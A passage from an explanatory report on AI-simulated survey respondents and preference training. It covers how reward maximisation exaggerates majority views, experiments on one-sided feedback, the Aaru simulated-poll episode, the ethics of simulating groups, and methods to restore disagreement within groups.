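However, setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the starting model's odds to the power 0.1, so text it considers a million times less likely than a good response becomes only four times less likely if both have the same reward. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines at high values of $\alpha$ and recommend a compromise. They illustrate the method with $\alpha$ at 0.2, which still turns a 60/40 preference into 88/12.

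Experiments on Mistral-7B models compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO. Soft Preference Learning balanced variety and quality better than raising the temperature in all nine comparisons, and it beat every sampling method tested in six. It also brought the models' confidence in multiple-choice answers closer to their actual accuracy. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 58% of difficult grade-school math problems at least once, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at a higher temperature. Ordinary DPO did best on problems of medium difficulty.

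The most relevant test used 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz. The models wrote 32 responses to each statement, and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response agreed. Soft Preference Learning produced a wider range of positions than ordinary DPO and more coherent text than high-temperature sampling. But the test had no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the wider range matches the views of any population. None of the experiments checked whether a known split among raters reappears in the policy's responses, which is what the theorem is about.

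### The case for favoring the majority

A user who asks a chatbot for help usually wants one good response. When the only information available is what most users prefer, a chatbot that always gives that response pleases more of them than one that chooses at random in proportion to their preferences. For many requests, developers should therefore want the chatbot to favor the majority.

Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as long as users can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat but should switch once it learns the user is vegan. The argument for defaulting to the majority's response also weakens as the number of choices grows. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the same user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If users split 60/40 on each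 preference and the three are independent, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

The argument doesn't work for a model meant to represent a group's opinions. Someone who asks what Republicans think about a policy needs to know how many disagree, and a model that gives the majority's view 98% of the time gets that wrong. Max-min training, which favors the worst-off group, wouldn't solve this, because the same arithmetic can remove disagreement within that group.

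Another defense is that overweighting the majority filters out noise. Suppose everyone in a group prefers $a$ but chooses wrongly in 40% of comparisons. The labels split 60/40, and a policy that gives $a$ 98.3% of the time is closer to what people want than one that gives it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues consider this a possible reason quality falls when $\alpha$ is high. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in one widely used preference dataset, and the researchers note that much of the disagreement may be random.

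*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues instead that disagreement between raters reflects real differences in preference, citing Fleisig and colleagues (2023) and Jiang and colleagues (2025). Each explanation is probably true of some disagreements, but a single comparison per person can't show which one applies.

The argument that taking the majority removes noise is much less convincing for simulated raters. A majority vote cancels mistakes in different directions, but Suchecki and Florès found that models systematically overuse certain cues in a persona. If thousands of simulated women share a mistaken preference because the prompt says "woman", the majority vote keeps the mistake and removes the few answers that were right.

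### Training on one side's preferences

The formula describes the best possible policy, so it can't show how far real training moves a model. Dierking and colleagues measured this by training models toward one side of disagreements over cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, and the action labeled as preferred always came from the same side. Simulated group members who always gave the modal answer would produce similarly one-sided labels.

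GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 4 all came to favor the trained side. With ordinary fine-tuning, they chose it on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened even when the model had originally leaned the other way, and the preference carried over to areas of life the training questions hadn't covered.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. With DPO and with reinforcement learning from a reward model, this decline was greater under a weaker penalty after the same number of training steps. The models mostly seemed unable to recognize which response fit the requested view, and few of the failures were outright refusals. When writing their own responses, they could still argue for the untrained side until later in training, but that ability eventually declined too.

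This loss seems partly reversible. The researchers gave Llama-3.1 a little extra training in matching responses to views, and its success at taking either side on request rose from near zero to over 90%. The training examples were worded much like the test, so some of the recovery may come from practice at a similar task. The model mostly kept its trained default, which suggests that a developer can give a model a firm default without losing its ability to take the other side.

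These results also matter for silicon sampling, because a chatbot trained on one group's majority opinions might be worse at simulating other groups. Persona prompting relies on the ability that training weakened. This is a plausible extension of the results, but Dierking and colleagues didn't test it with demographic personas in the main experiment.

### From simulated people to a trained policy

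In PERSONA, a dataset by Castricato and colleagues (2025) that Dierking and colleagues cite, a language model plays synthetic people and chooses between responses. But no published experiment seems to train one policy on a group's simulated preferences and another on the same group's real preferences, then compare the two. The closest experiment uses synthetic people whose preferences come directly from surveys.

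In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on feedback from different audiences. One audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other was the reverse. The starting model wrote eight candidate answers to each of 500 Pew questions. Fifty synthetic users then each preferred the answer with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least. The data therefore contained no disagreement within a group, as in Zhao and colleagues' training pairs.

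The researchers trained the models with DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and tested them on 160 new questions where the parties differ widely.

| Model | New questions on which the paired models chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all 15 runs, the model with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats relative to Republicans. Some of the divergence could be chance, since the main experiment didn't compare two models trained on the same audience. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that chance plays a limited part, because its paired models differed on 31.9% of questions with separate audiences but only 3.8% when both received feedback from the whole population. Even with separate audiences, the average political difference was only about 6 percentage points of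 relative party support, so many of the changed answers didn't follow party lines closely.

The amount of training also mattered. With a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the paired models differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.8% for Mistral. $\beta$ was the same, so the formula alone can't predict how far a particular policy will move. In the smaller experiment, raising the number of synthetic users from 10 to 50 per question increased the divergence from 20.6% to 32.9%. The best possible policy depends on the shares of users, not their number, so this increase probably came from the extra training.

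Some of the changes spread to subjects left out of the training. When the researchers removed a whole subject, such as economic policy, from the training questions, the paired Qwen models still differed on about 34% to 40% of questions about it, depending on the prompt. The effect was weaker and less consistent for the other two models. A model trained on a group's views about some issues may therefore take the party line on others, which could add to the excessive consistency that Barrie and Cerina found in simulated opinions.

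These experiments show that feedback without dissent can change a model's answers to new questions. They don't measure preference collapse, because the researchers recorded only each model's top answer and not how often it would give other answers. Full pooling made the paired models agree, but this result has the same limitation, because both models could have agreed on the majority's answers and lost everyone else's.

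The evidence is therefore stronger for some steps of the process than for others. Chen and colleagues found that demographics determined simulated respondents' answers too strongly, but other studies found the differences between groups too small. Maximizing reward provably enlarges whatever majority the labels contain. In experiments, one-sided labels moved real models by an amount that depended on the training. The claim that simulated labels would produce a caricature in a trained chatbot is an inference, and the reward model is the least certain step. *Reward Model Perspectives* found that naming a group barely changed the scores of older reward models. If that is still true, developers who only name the group in the prompt would get similar chatbots for every group, each favoring whatever the reward model already scored highly.

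The inference is stronger when developers train on labels that contain only each group's majority answer, as Zhao and colleagues did. These labels already exclude dissenting answers, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether a simulation would have exaggerated the majority's lead.

### Simulated answers as training text

Simulated opinions could also reach later models without deliberate preference training. For example, if someone published simulated answers as survey data, developers might collect them from the web as training text.

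Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on simulated respondents to predict some workplace answers from others, then applied it to real employees. Its average $R^2$ was −0.14, worse than predicting the average answer for everyone. The same method trained on real employees scored 0.28. The simulated data also showed statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven pathways where the human data showed none. A language model trained on such results could learn relationships that don't exist.

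How much this matters depends on how much of the text is simulated. Suppose that human writing on a topic expresses support 60% of the time and a chatbot trained on that majority expresses it 98.3% of the time. Support would rise to 64% if the chatbot wrote a tenth of a new model's pretraining text on the topic, and to 79% if it wrote half. The new model would then learn the higher share as though it were public opinion, and later training could raise it again.

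User feedback could create a different loop. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models, each of which learned from its own users' feedback. Small initial differences grew because each model attracted users who pushed it further in the same direction. Giving every model the same feedback largely prevented this.

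The simulation's default settings put users' sensitivity to political fit near the top of the range that the human experiment supports. With less sensitive users or a stronger pull toward neutrality, the differences between models don't grow. The simulation also moves each model toward its audience's average opinion, so a model can move away from its rivals but can't settle at a more extreme position than its users' average. The fine-tuning experiment had no such limit, because its synthetic users always preferred their party's most popular answer. A loop that combined majority-only labels with separate audiences could therefore exaggerate opinion more than the simulation suggests, but nobody seems to have run one.

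## Harm to decisions and to the people described

A caricature can do harm even if no other model is trained on it, because people already act on simulated opinion. The clients of Aaru, a startup that simulates survey respondents, include the consulting firm EY and McDonald's, according to *AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article on the election-forecasting site Silver Bulletin. The research companies Ipsos and Qualtrics are also developing simulated panels. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* warns that the ease of using personas makes their errors hard to spot.

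### A simulation reported as public opinion

On March 19, 2026, the news site Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of a maternal health center at the Arkansas nonprofit Heartland Forward. The story reported "new findings" by Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Weatherby and Recht pointed out in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that readers originally had to click through the links to learn that Aaru had simulated these people. Axios later described Aaru in the story as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change.

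Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports trust in physicians at 52.6% and trust in nurses at 52.1%, so a three-point error could erase either majority. Larger errors are common. When the survey company Verasight tested simulated respondents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, their topline results were off by 6.6 points.

The results for groups are riskier to use. Heartland Forward reported that 51.1% of Black respondents and 28.8% of White respondents were extremely concerned about maternal mortality, and that the share was 14.9 points higher among women than among men. The document has no human answers to compare these figures with, so the real gaps could be larger or smaller. An organization that used them to plan its outreach could easily spend money in the wrong places.

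Other figures describe experiences that the simulated respondents can't have had. Nearly 60% reported that they or someone close to them had gone through complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The figure was 67.7% among rural respondents, and Heartland Forward concluded from this that the crisis affects rural communities more directly. But the 67.7% is only a model's prediction of how often rural families experience these complications, and a state shouldn't use it to decide where to open clinics.

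The document also states that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects. Simulated respondents don't get tired, but the claim about bias is wrong. In Suchecki and Florès's European study, for example, both models overstated people's political engagement and support for redistribution.

The numbers kept spreading after one story was corrected. On March 31, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the nonprofit's figure that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, again without mentioning a simulation. In July, a Heartland Forward project commissioned a survey of 1,001 real registered voters, and 77% said maternal health in the country needs to improve, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). The two questions are too different for this result to confirm or refute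 the simulated 88%.

The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne responded to the original story by refusing to use any poll that includes AI respondents. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains that averaging polls works partly because different pollsters make different mistakes. Simulations tend to share their mistakes, since they rely on similar text and sometimes on the same earlier polls. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that she worries politicians may use AI to learn what the public thinks, then present the results to the public as reality.

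### Simulated voters in campaigns

It is unclear how many political campaigns use simulated voters. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that any campaigns doing so were keeping it "incredibly quiet". Simulated voters are attractive in small districts, where pollsters struggle to find enough people to interview. A campaign can create more bots instead, as the polling firm GQR notes in *AI is coming for polling, too*.

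Aaru's election record is mixed. Its simulation of a New York primary in June 2024 came within 371 votes of the result, according to Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024). The day before that year's presidential election, Aaru had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Most polls of real people also showed the swing states close to tied, so the miss was ordinary, but it doesn't support the company's claim to be more accurate than polls.

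Campaigns also use focus groups, in which a moderator leads a discussion among six to ten people. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose conditions for replacing them with simulations. The most important consideration is the purpose of the focus group. A party that wants to see how people form a view together, by adopting one another's phrases or giving way in an argument, always needs real people, because simulated participants are too agreeable, drift out of character and suppress minority views.

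Whether a party can use a simulation only to compare messages depends on how much damage a wrong answer would do and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters. Generic chatbot personas are acceptable only for low-stakes internal work. Riskier decisions require better data, and for the riskiest ones a party can use a simulation to choose what to test, but not to replace a test on real people. Novelli told Karpas that a party shouldn't rely on a simulated focus group to decide whether to enter an alliance.

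These rules are sensible, but comparing messages can depend on minority views too. Suppose a slogan pleases 70% of a party's supporters and makes the rest consider staying home. A simulation that gives everyone the majority's reaction would predict that the slogan pleases every supporter. The party should therefore ask whether an unhappy minority could change the decision, even when choosing between only two slogans.

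The low cost of simulations creates another problem, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". A faction within a party could rerun a simulation until it gets the answer it wants. Factions already leak and select findings from human focus groups, but repeating a focus group takes more time and money than rerunning a simulation.

### A test on the 2026 Senate races

Many tests of simulated voters use past elections, whose results may be in the model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) avoided this problem by making its forecasts five weeks before the vote. For each of 14 competitive races, the researchers drew 1,000 personas designed to match the state's population and its 2024 vote, then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how likely each persona was to support each candidate. They compared the forecasts with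 polling averages from the same day.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result. Fixing the forecasts in advance limits how much that interest could have affected the outcome, but Verasight also built the simulation, and a different simulation might have done better. The polls' advantage is modest. Without the average lean, the typical error would be about 6.0 points for the simulation ($\sqrt{8.3^2-5.7^2}$) and 5.1 for the polls ($\sqrt{6.4^2-3.8^2}$). With only 14 races, a difference of one correct winner is very weak evidence.

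Compared with estimates from the CNN Voter Poll, the simulation usually got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but made them too small. It was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Campaigns have the most to learn about these voters, because their choices are harder to predict from party loyalty. A campaign that relied on the simulation would underestimate how differently it needs to approach them. If a simulation instead exaggerates differences or ranks the wrong group highest, as Chen and colleagues often found, the campaign will target the wrong segment.

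Verasight's earlier test of digital twins shows that overall results can be tolerably accurate despite such errors. The simulated answers were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, roughly twice the error in the overall results. The model's estimates for every group were too close to an even split. If it understates support among Democrats and overstates it among Republicans, the two errors partly cancel in the total.

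### The wrong of speaking for others

Wang and colleagues argue that simulating a marginalized group can mislead the user and also wrong the group's members through epistemic injustice, which means treating people as less credible or less necessary sources of knowledge because of who they are. Disabled people have long experienced this. Caretakers and relatives of autistic people have often advocated medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma was ignored. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of working with blind people. A company does much the same when it asks a language model what blind customers want. If the model draws on what sighted people write about blindness, its answers will also repeat their mistakes.

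Wang and colleagues think the harm of simulating a group's answers depends on the question. It is greatest when only the group's members could answer with authority, as with "What is it like to be a woman in tech?" It is smaller for political opinions, which identity influences but doesn't define, and smaller still for tasks such as labeling toxic comments. They accept simulation for some labeling that would be too expensive to do by hand. Occhipinti and colleagues later found that models given demographic profiles exaggerated racial differences in what people find offensive, which makes that exception look less safe.

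Their other moral objection is to essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature that makes them who they are. A prompt that specifies only "a Black woman" encourages the model to treat race and gender as what matters about her. Given that identity, GPT-4 produced greetings such as "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", while for "a White man" it produced "Hey buddy". Wang and colleagues consider such prompts easier to justify when a designer only wants a wide range of reactions, but even then they suggest basing personas on other traits where possible.

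### If the model were perfectly accurate

If a model reproduced every group's opinions exactly, including the disagreement within each group, it would not cause the harm that comes from portraying groups falsely. Naming a group in the prompt would not by itself make the output essentialist, because the model's simulated women would disagree as much as real women do, which is evidence against the idea that being a woman determines what someone thinks.

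Most of the objection to essentialism therefore depends on the model being inaccurate. The rest is an objection to sorting people by demographics, which pollsters also do whenever they report results by race or sex.

More accurate models would do less to answer the objection to speaking for others, because it doesn't depend on the answers being wrong. A perfect model might reproduce a blind woman's complaint that the researcher had asked the wrong question, but she would still have lost the choice of whether to answer, and with it any bargaining power that came from being needed. Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center makes a democratic version of this argument in the center's *Q&A*. She thinks AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people, because polls give the public a voice.

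The objection that simulating people silences them is a good argument against replacing people, but a weak one against predicting what they think. Election forecasters don't silence Black Americans by estimating how they will vote, because Black Americans still vote. But a city that closed a clinic after consulting only simulated patients would have denied the real patients a say, even if it had predicted their views correctly.

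Greater accuracy would make some harms worse. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated publics could be used to test manipulative messages at scale, and a more accurate simulation would make those tests more useful to the manipulator. An accurate digital twin of a named person also raises questions of privacy and consent that a crude stereotype doesn't.

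Nobody could know whether a model was still accurate without continuing to ask people. In a comment on the Silver Bulletin article, Nate Silver gives the example of young Black men who voted for Trump, a group that pollsters find hard to reach. He argues that a model might estimate their views reasonably well but would miss a shift in their opinions.

### The case for simulated respondents

The best evidence for simulation comes from prediction. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist who is otherwise skeptical of silicon sampling, calls language models excellent at prediction. He cites work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of randomized trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. The recent dates make it less likely that the models had read the results. But a trial's main result is usually an average effect, so this accuracy is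 little evidence that models can represent groups or dissenters.

Some direct evidence supports cheap pretesting with simulated reactions. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates reactions to a product or policy change before it is announced. AI judges rated simulated and real reactions without knowing which was which, and the main measure was the share of real concerns that the simulation had anticipated. The researchers concluded that the simulation captured the substance of the real reaction, but judges from different model families disagreed on whether the simulated reactions were too mild or too harsh. That disagreement may not matter much to a company that wants a list of likely complaints, because it can check each complaint itself and false alarms do little harm.

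Defenders are also right that human samples have serious faults. Focus groups attract people with free time, and one confident speaker can dominate the rest. In opt-in surveys, which anyone can join, some participants rush through to collect the reward and tend to give positive answers such as "yes". Kennedy notes that this tendency has led to false conclusions and forced news organizations to retract stories. Response rates to polls have collapsed, as Morris describes in *All polls are models now* (2026), so pollsters rely increasingly on statistical adjustments, which can fail. Morris reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) that polls in the last three weeks of the 2026 campaign put Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, which they were on track to win by about 14. Morris, who also co-wrote Verasight's Senate report, mostly blames the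 models that pollsters used to guess who would vote.

These faults are a reason to recruit and weight respondents better, not to replace them with simulations. An adjusted poll still contains new information from the people who answered, whereas a simulation contains only what the model already had, however many respondents it creates. In Verasight's test of digital twins, increasing their number from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error from 6.8 points to 6.7. Simulations built from polls also inherit the polls' faults.

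A group that rarely answers surveys may also have written little of the text that models learn from, which weakens the argument for using models to simulate hard-to-reach groups. Wang and colleagues point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet. Harvard's Ash Center describes a possible remedy, in which each simulated person, before answering, reads the news that people in the same demographic would see. But someone has to decide what news that is, and a guess based on the group's label can bring the stereotype back.

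Ben Warner, a co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, offers a more modest defense. He told Silver Bulletin that simulations and polls are different tools, and that failed academic tests don't show that a well-funded system can't work. He also shared a comparison in which his company's method beat one from a recent academic paper. His point about the academic tests is reasonable, but a customer who cares about particular groups would need evidence that the system is accurate for those groups.

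### What each use requires

Whether caricature matters depends on what someone plans to do with the answers.

| Use | What the simulation has to get right |
|---|---|
| Finding confusing questions or likely complaints | A wide range of reactions, but not how common each one is |
| Ranking products or slogans for a whole market | The order of the overall averages |
| Forecasting a close election | The topline, to within a point or two |
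| Choosing which groups to target | The size and direction of group differences |
| Deciding how many people to interview | The spread of opinion |
| Anticipating a revolt among supporters | The number of dissenters and their reasons |
| Reporting what a group thinks | Group differences and disagreement within the group |

Someone who needs only the overall results of a survey may not need simulated people. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), by researchers with a commercial interest in simulated panels, tested panels whose members had to give definite answers. It compared them with a single question to the same model that named no persona, and the single question came closer to the real totals in all nine comparisons. The panels also lost minority answers. In 66 of the 128 combinations of model and answer option tested, no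 simulated person chose the option.

Simulations are hardest to defend when they are used to study people who disagree with most of their group. Natalie Jackson, a pollster at GQR, gives the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 both for Trump and for expanding abortion rights. A campaign in either state would badly want to understand these voters, but a simulation that ties opinions too closely to party is likely to leave them out. Hagner has heard from colleagues that simulated voters in early experiments could not be made as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. A candidate who tested a message on simulated voters like these could be unprepared for the hostility of real voters.

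## Ways to reduce caricature, and how to check a model

Developers can try to reduce caricature by changing the prompt, the data they give a model about people, the training, or the reward, or by correcting the results afterwards. Most of these remedies do more to restore disagreement within groups than to get the differences between groups right, so anyone who needs a model to capture both has to test for each.

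### Asking for shares instead of answers

The easiest remedy is to ask for a probability for every answer option instead of a single answer. Chen and colleagues measured the benefit with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match exactly and 1 when they have no answers in common. Asking for probabilities reduced the divergence between simulated and real answers to their US questions from 0.056–0.090 across models to 0.011–0.023. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.27–0.38 to 0.04–0.05. That excludes Llama 3.1 8B, which gave unusable output for 85% of the prompts.

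These figures pool all respondents, so they can't show whether estimates for individual groups improved. Gong and colleagues' tests suggest that they often do, since stated distributions usually came closer to the answers of particular groups. But Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index stayed positive when the models gave probabilities. Asking for shares therefore restores many of the missing dissenting answers, but it doesn't reliably stop a model from tying opinions too closely to group membership.

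The benefit disappears if a developer keeps only the most probable option for each simulated person, so the developer should sample answers randomly instead. Interview-style prompts, and names in place of demographic labels, are just as easy to try, but there is less evidence that they help.

### More data about each person

A digital twin should be harder to caricature than a persona, because the model has data on how the real person differs from the group. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of this idea. They gave GPT-4.1 each American participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances, reasoning and background, about 128,000 characters per person. The model then took part in new studies that the same person also completed. The 19 studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and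 willingness to share misinformation.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so an error of one point on a seven-point scale still scores 0.83. Adding hundreds of answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If the model uses demographics to predict 3 for both, each prediction is off by one point. Twins that predict 3 and 5 are also off by one point each, but they rank the two people correctly.

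The twins still showed flattening, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average twin answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the average human one, and Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the human average as well. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.

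Peng and colleagues conclude that twins stereotype, partly because the twins' answers were closer to those of demographic personas (an average distance of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the real people (0.25). But real answers vary in ways nobody could predict, so two sets of good guesses will usually be closer to each other than to the truth. The nearly equal accuracies of the twins and personas are better evidence that the model makes little use of the individual's answers.

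Using a better model doesn't seem to solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried alternatives including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' answers, but none beat GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which had a correlation of 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record did about as well. Pew's twins, which also drew on real panelists' earlier answers, exaggerated the differences between groups.

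Verasight uses the term "digital twin" more loosely. In the last of the four experiments it published in June 2026, it drew 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews to give each one a party, ideology, past vote and other attitudes. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each answer to 16 questions. It came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on the vote for Congress, close to the error of a real poll of 1,000 people. It was off by 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training.

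The same simulation pulled Democrats and Republicans toward an even split, and the language model may not be the main cause. Verasight fitted a separate statistical model for each political trait. If it also drew the traits separately, many simulated Democrats would have a conservative ideology or a past vote for Trump, and a sensible prediction for such a person would be in the middle. The pull didn't affect Black people, young people or college graduates in the same way, and their defining traits came directly from the census. This explanation is a guess, but a developer could test it by giving each simulated person all the political traits of one real respondent.

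### Describing values instead of demographics

If demographics say little about a person, a developer could describe the person's values instead. Sorensen and colleagues had one language model read some of a rater's earlier ratings and write a short value profile. They trained a second model to predict the rater's other ratings from the profile, then tested it on people it hadn't seen. To find out how much the summary loses, they compared the error, $L$, under three conditions:

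$$\text{share of information kept}=\frac{L_{\text{nothing}}-L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{nothing}}-L_{\text{ratings}}}$$

Profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings on all four large datasets. The model also predicted better from profiles than from demographics on four of the five datasets with demographic data, all but the Pew opinion questions. It usually did best with both.

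Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters with similar profiles. On the Pew questions, two clusters kept 51% of the useful information, and eight clusters did about as well as a separate profile for everyone. The clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. A developer who can choose the groups should prefer clusters like these, because their members agree more and a single prediction misrepresents fewer of them. But a pollster who has to report what women or Black adults think can't replace those groups with clusters. Sorensen and colleagues scored predictions about individuals, so it is unclear how well profiles reproduce the gaps between demographic groups.

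Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, applied a similar idea to ten countries and territories. They turned real respondents' answers to some World Values Survey questions into written descriptions of their values, then had models play those respondents and answer other questions from the survey. For most combinations of model and country, this predicted the national average better than naming the country or listing demographics. The improvement was largest for places such as Ghana, which probably appear rarely in training text.

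The answers were still too uniform. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a term that restores the average. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$, which has the value $r_k$ on the scale, the new probability is

$$q_k\;\propto\;p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

where $T$ sets the spread and $\beta$ takes whatever value keeps the average unchanged. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty in reward training.) Suppose that a model gives the five points of a scale probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 70% and 10%, for an average of 3.84. A temperature of 2 alone would lower the average to 3.58. With the extra term, the average stays at 3.84 while the variance rises from 0.47 to 0.91.

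The researchers chose $T$ for each question using only the other questions, and the calibrated answers varied about as much as people's. This remedies flattening well, but it can't change a gap between groups, because each simulated person keeps the same average answer and so each group does too. Value personas could also replace one kind of over-determination with another. In the European study, GPT-5-mini relied far too heavily on whichever value resembled the question, and Abels and colleagues didn't check for this.

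### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning on real surveys can correct both a group's average and the disagreement around it, because the training data contain the share of the group that gave each answer. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset of such shares, SubPOP, and tested them on Pew topics left out of training, using the normalized earth mover's distance. With the best prompts, four models had distances of 0.138 to 0.173 from the human answers, hardly better than giving every option the same probability (0.178). Fine-tuning reduced the distances to between 0.094 and 0.106. Two samples of real people would differ by about 0.031.

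Fine-tuning improved Llama 2 7B by a similar amount for every group, closing between 38% and 54% of the distance between the prompted model and the human floor in all 22. It also closed about 45% of that distance for age groups, which weren't in the training data. Fine-tuning taught the model to tell groups apart as well. Before fine-tuning, its predictions for one level of education fit the other levels about equally well. Afterwards, they fit neighboring levels better than distant ones, as real people's answers do. Suh and colleagues didn't report whether the simulated gaps between groups were the right size.

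Training on a group's most common answer would not have worked as well. Suh and colleagues compared their method with Modular Pluralism, which combines several models trained on text from different communities. Modular Pluralism failed to identify the most common answer 56% of the time, compared with 73% for prompting. But its distance from the human answers was 0.285, worse than giving every answer equal probability.

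A remaining distance of 0.10 is large. On a yes-or-no question, it means an error of 10 percentage points, which is larger than many real differences between groups. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much training data would reduce the distance only to 0.07 for one of their models. Each of their groups is defined by a single attribute, so the tests don't show how well the method would work for groups such as older Hispanic women. They also don't show how well it would work after opinions change.

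Survey answers seem to be harder to predict for new questions than for new groups. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on the answers of whole countries. Their method did better than the alternatives on new questions, new countries and a new survey, but even the best models struggled, especially with new questions.

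Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) reported more discouraging results in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, where they fine-tuned models on SubPOP and had them answer two newer Pew questions and a dietary survey. On the Pew questions, the average answer was off by 45% and 33%, compared with 48% and 31% for models that only had a demographic profile in the prompt. On daily calories, fine-tuning on opinion questions raised the error from 88% to 181%. Three questions are too few to overturn Suh and colleagues' results on hundreds, and estimating calories is very different from predicting opinions, but the results show that a good average score doesn't guarantee an improvement on a new question.

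Training can also target the differences between groups directly. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that Distribution Shift Alignment, which trains a model on how the distribution of answers changes from one group to another, needs 53% to 69% less real data. That seems like the right training target for reducing gap inflation and gap shrinkage, but needing less data doesn't mean the model gets the gaps right.

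### Rewards for more than one group

If a developer is training a chatbot, better simulated answers aren't enough, because maximizing reward can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. One solution is to change what the training rewards. Under a distributional group objective, the model does best when its answers for a group match the group's shares. The penalty is the cross-entropy from survey fine-tuning, added up over groups:

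$$-\sum_g w_g\sum_a p_g(a)\ln\pi(a\mid g)$$

Here $p_g(a)$ is the share of group $g$ that prefers response $a$, $\pi(a\mid g)$ is how often the model gives that response when answering for the group, and $w_g$ is the group's weight. Soft Preference Learning is meant to achieve a similar result by changing the penalty in reward training.

The shares are hard to estimate because preference datasets rarely have many people judging the same item. Sorensen and colleagues recommend modeling individuals and adding up the results, which avoids this problem but requires several judgments from each person.

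Max-min training addresses a different problem, in which a large group outvotes a small one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single reward model must serve some groups badly when groups disagree. The minimum loss is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences or a smaller share of the data. In one experiment, most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

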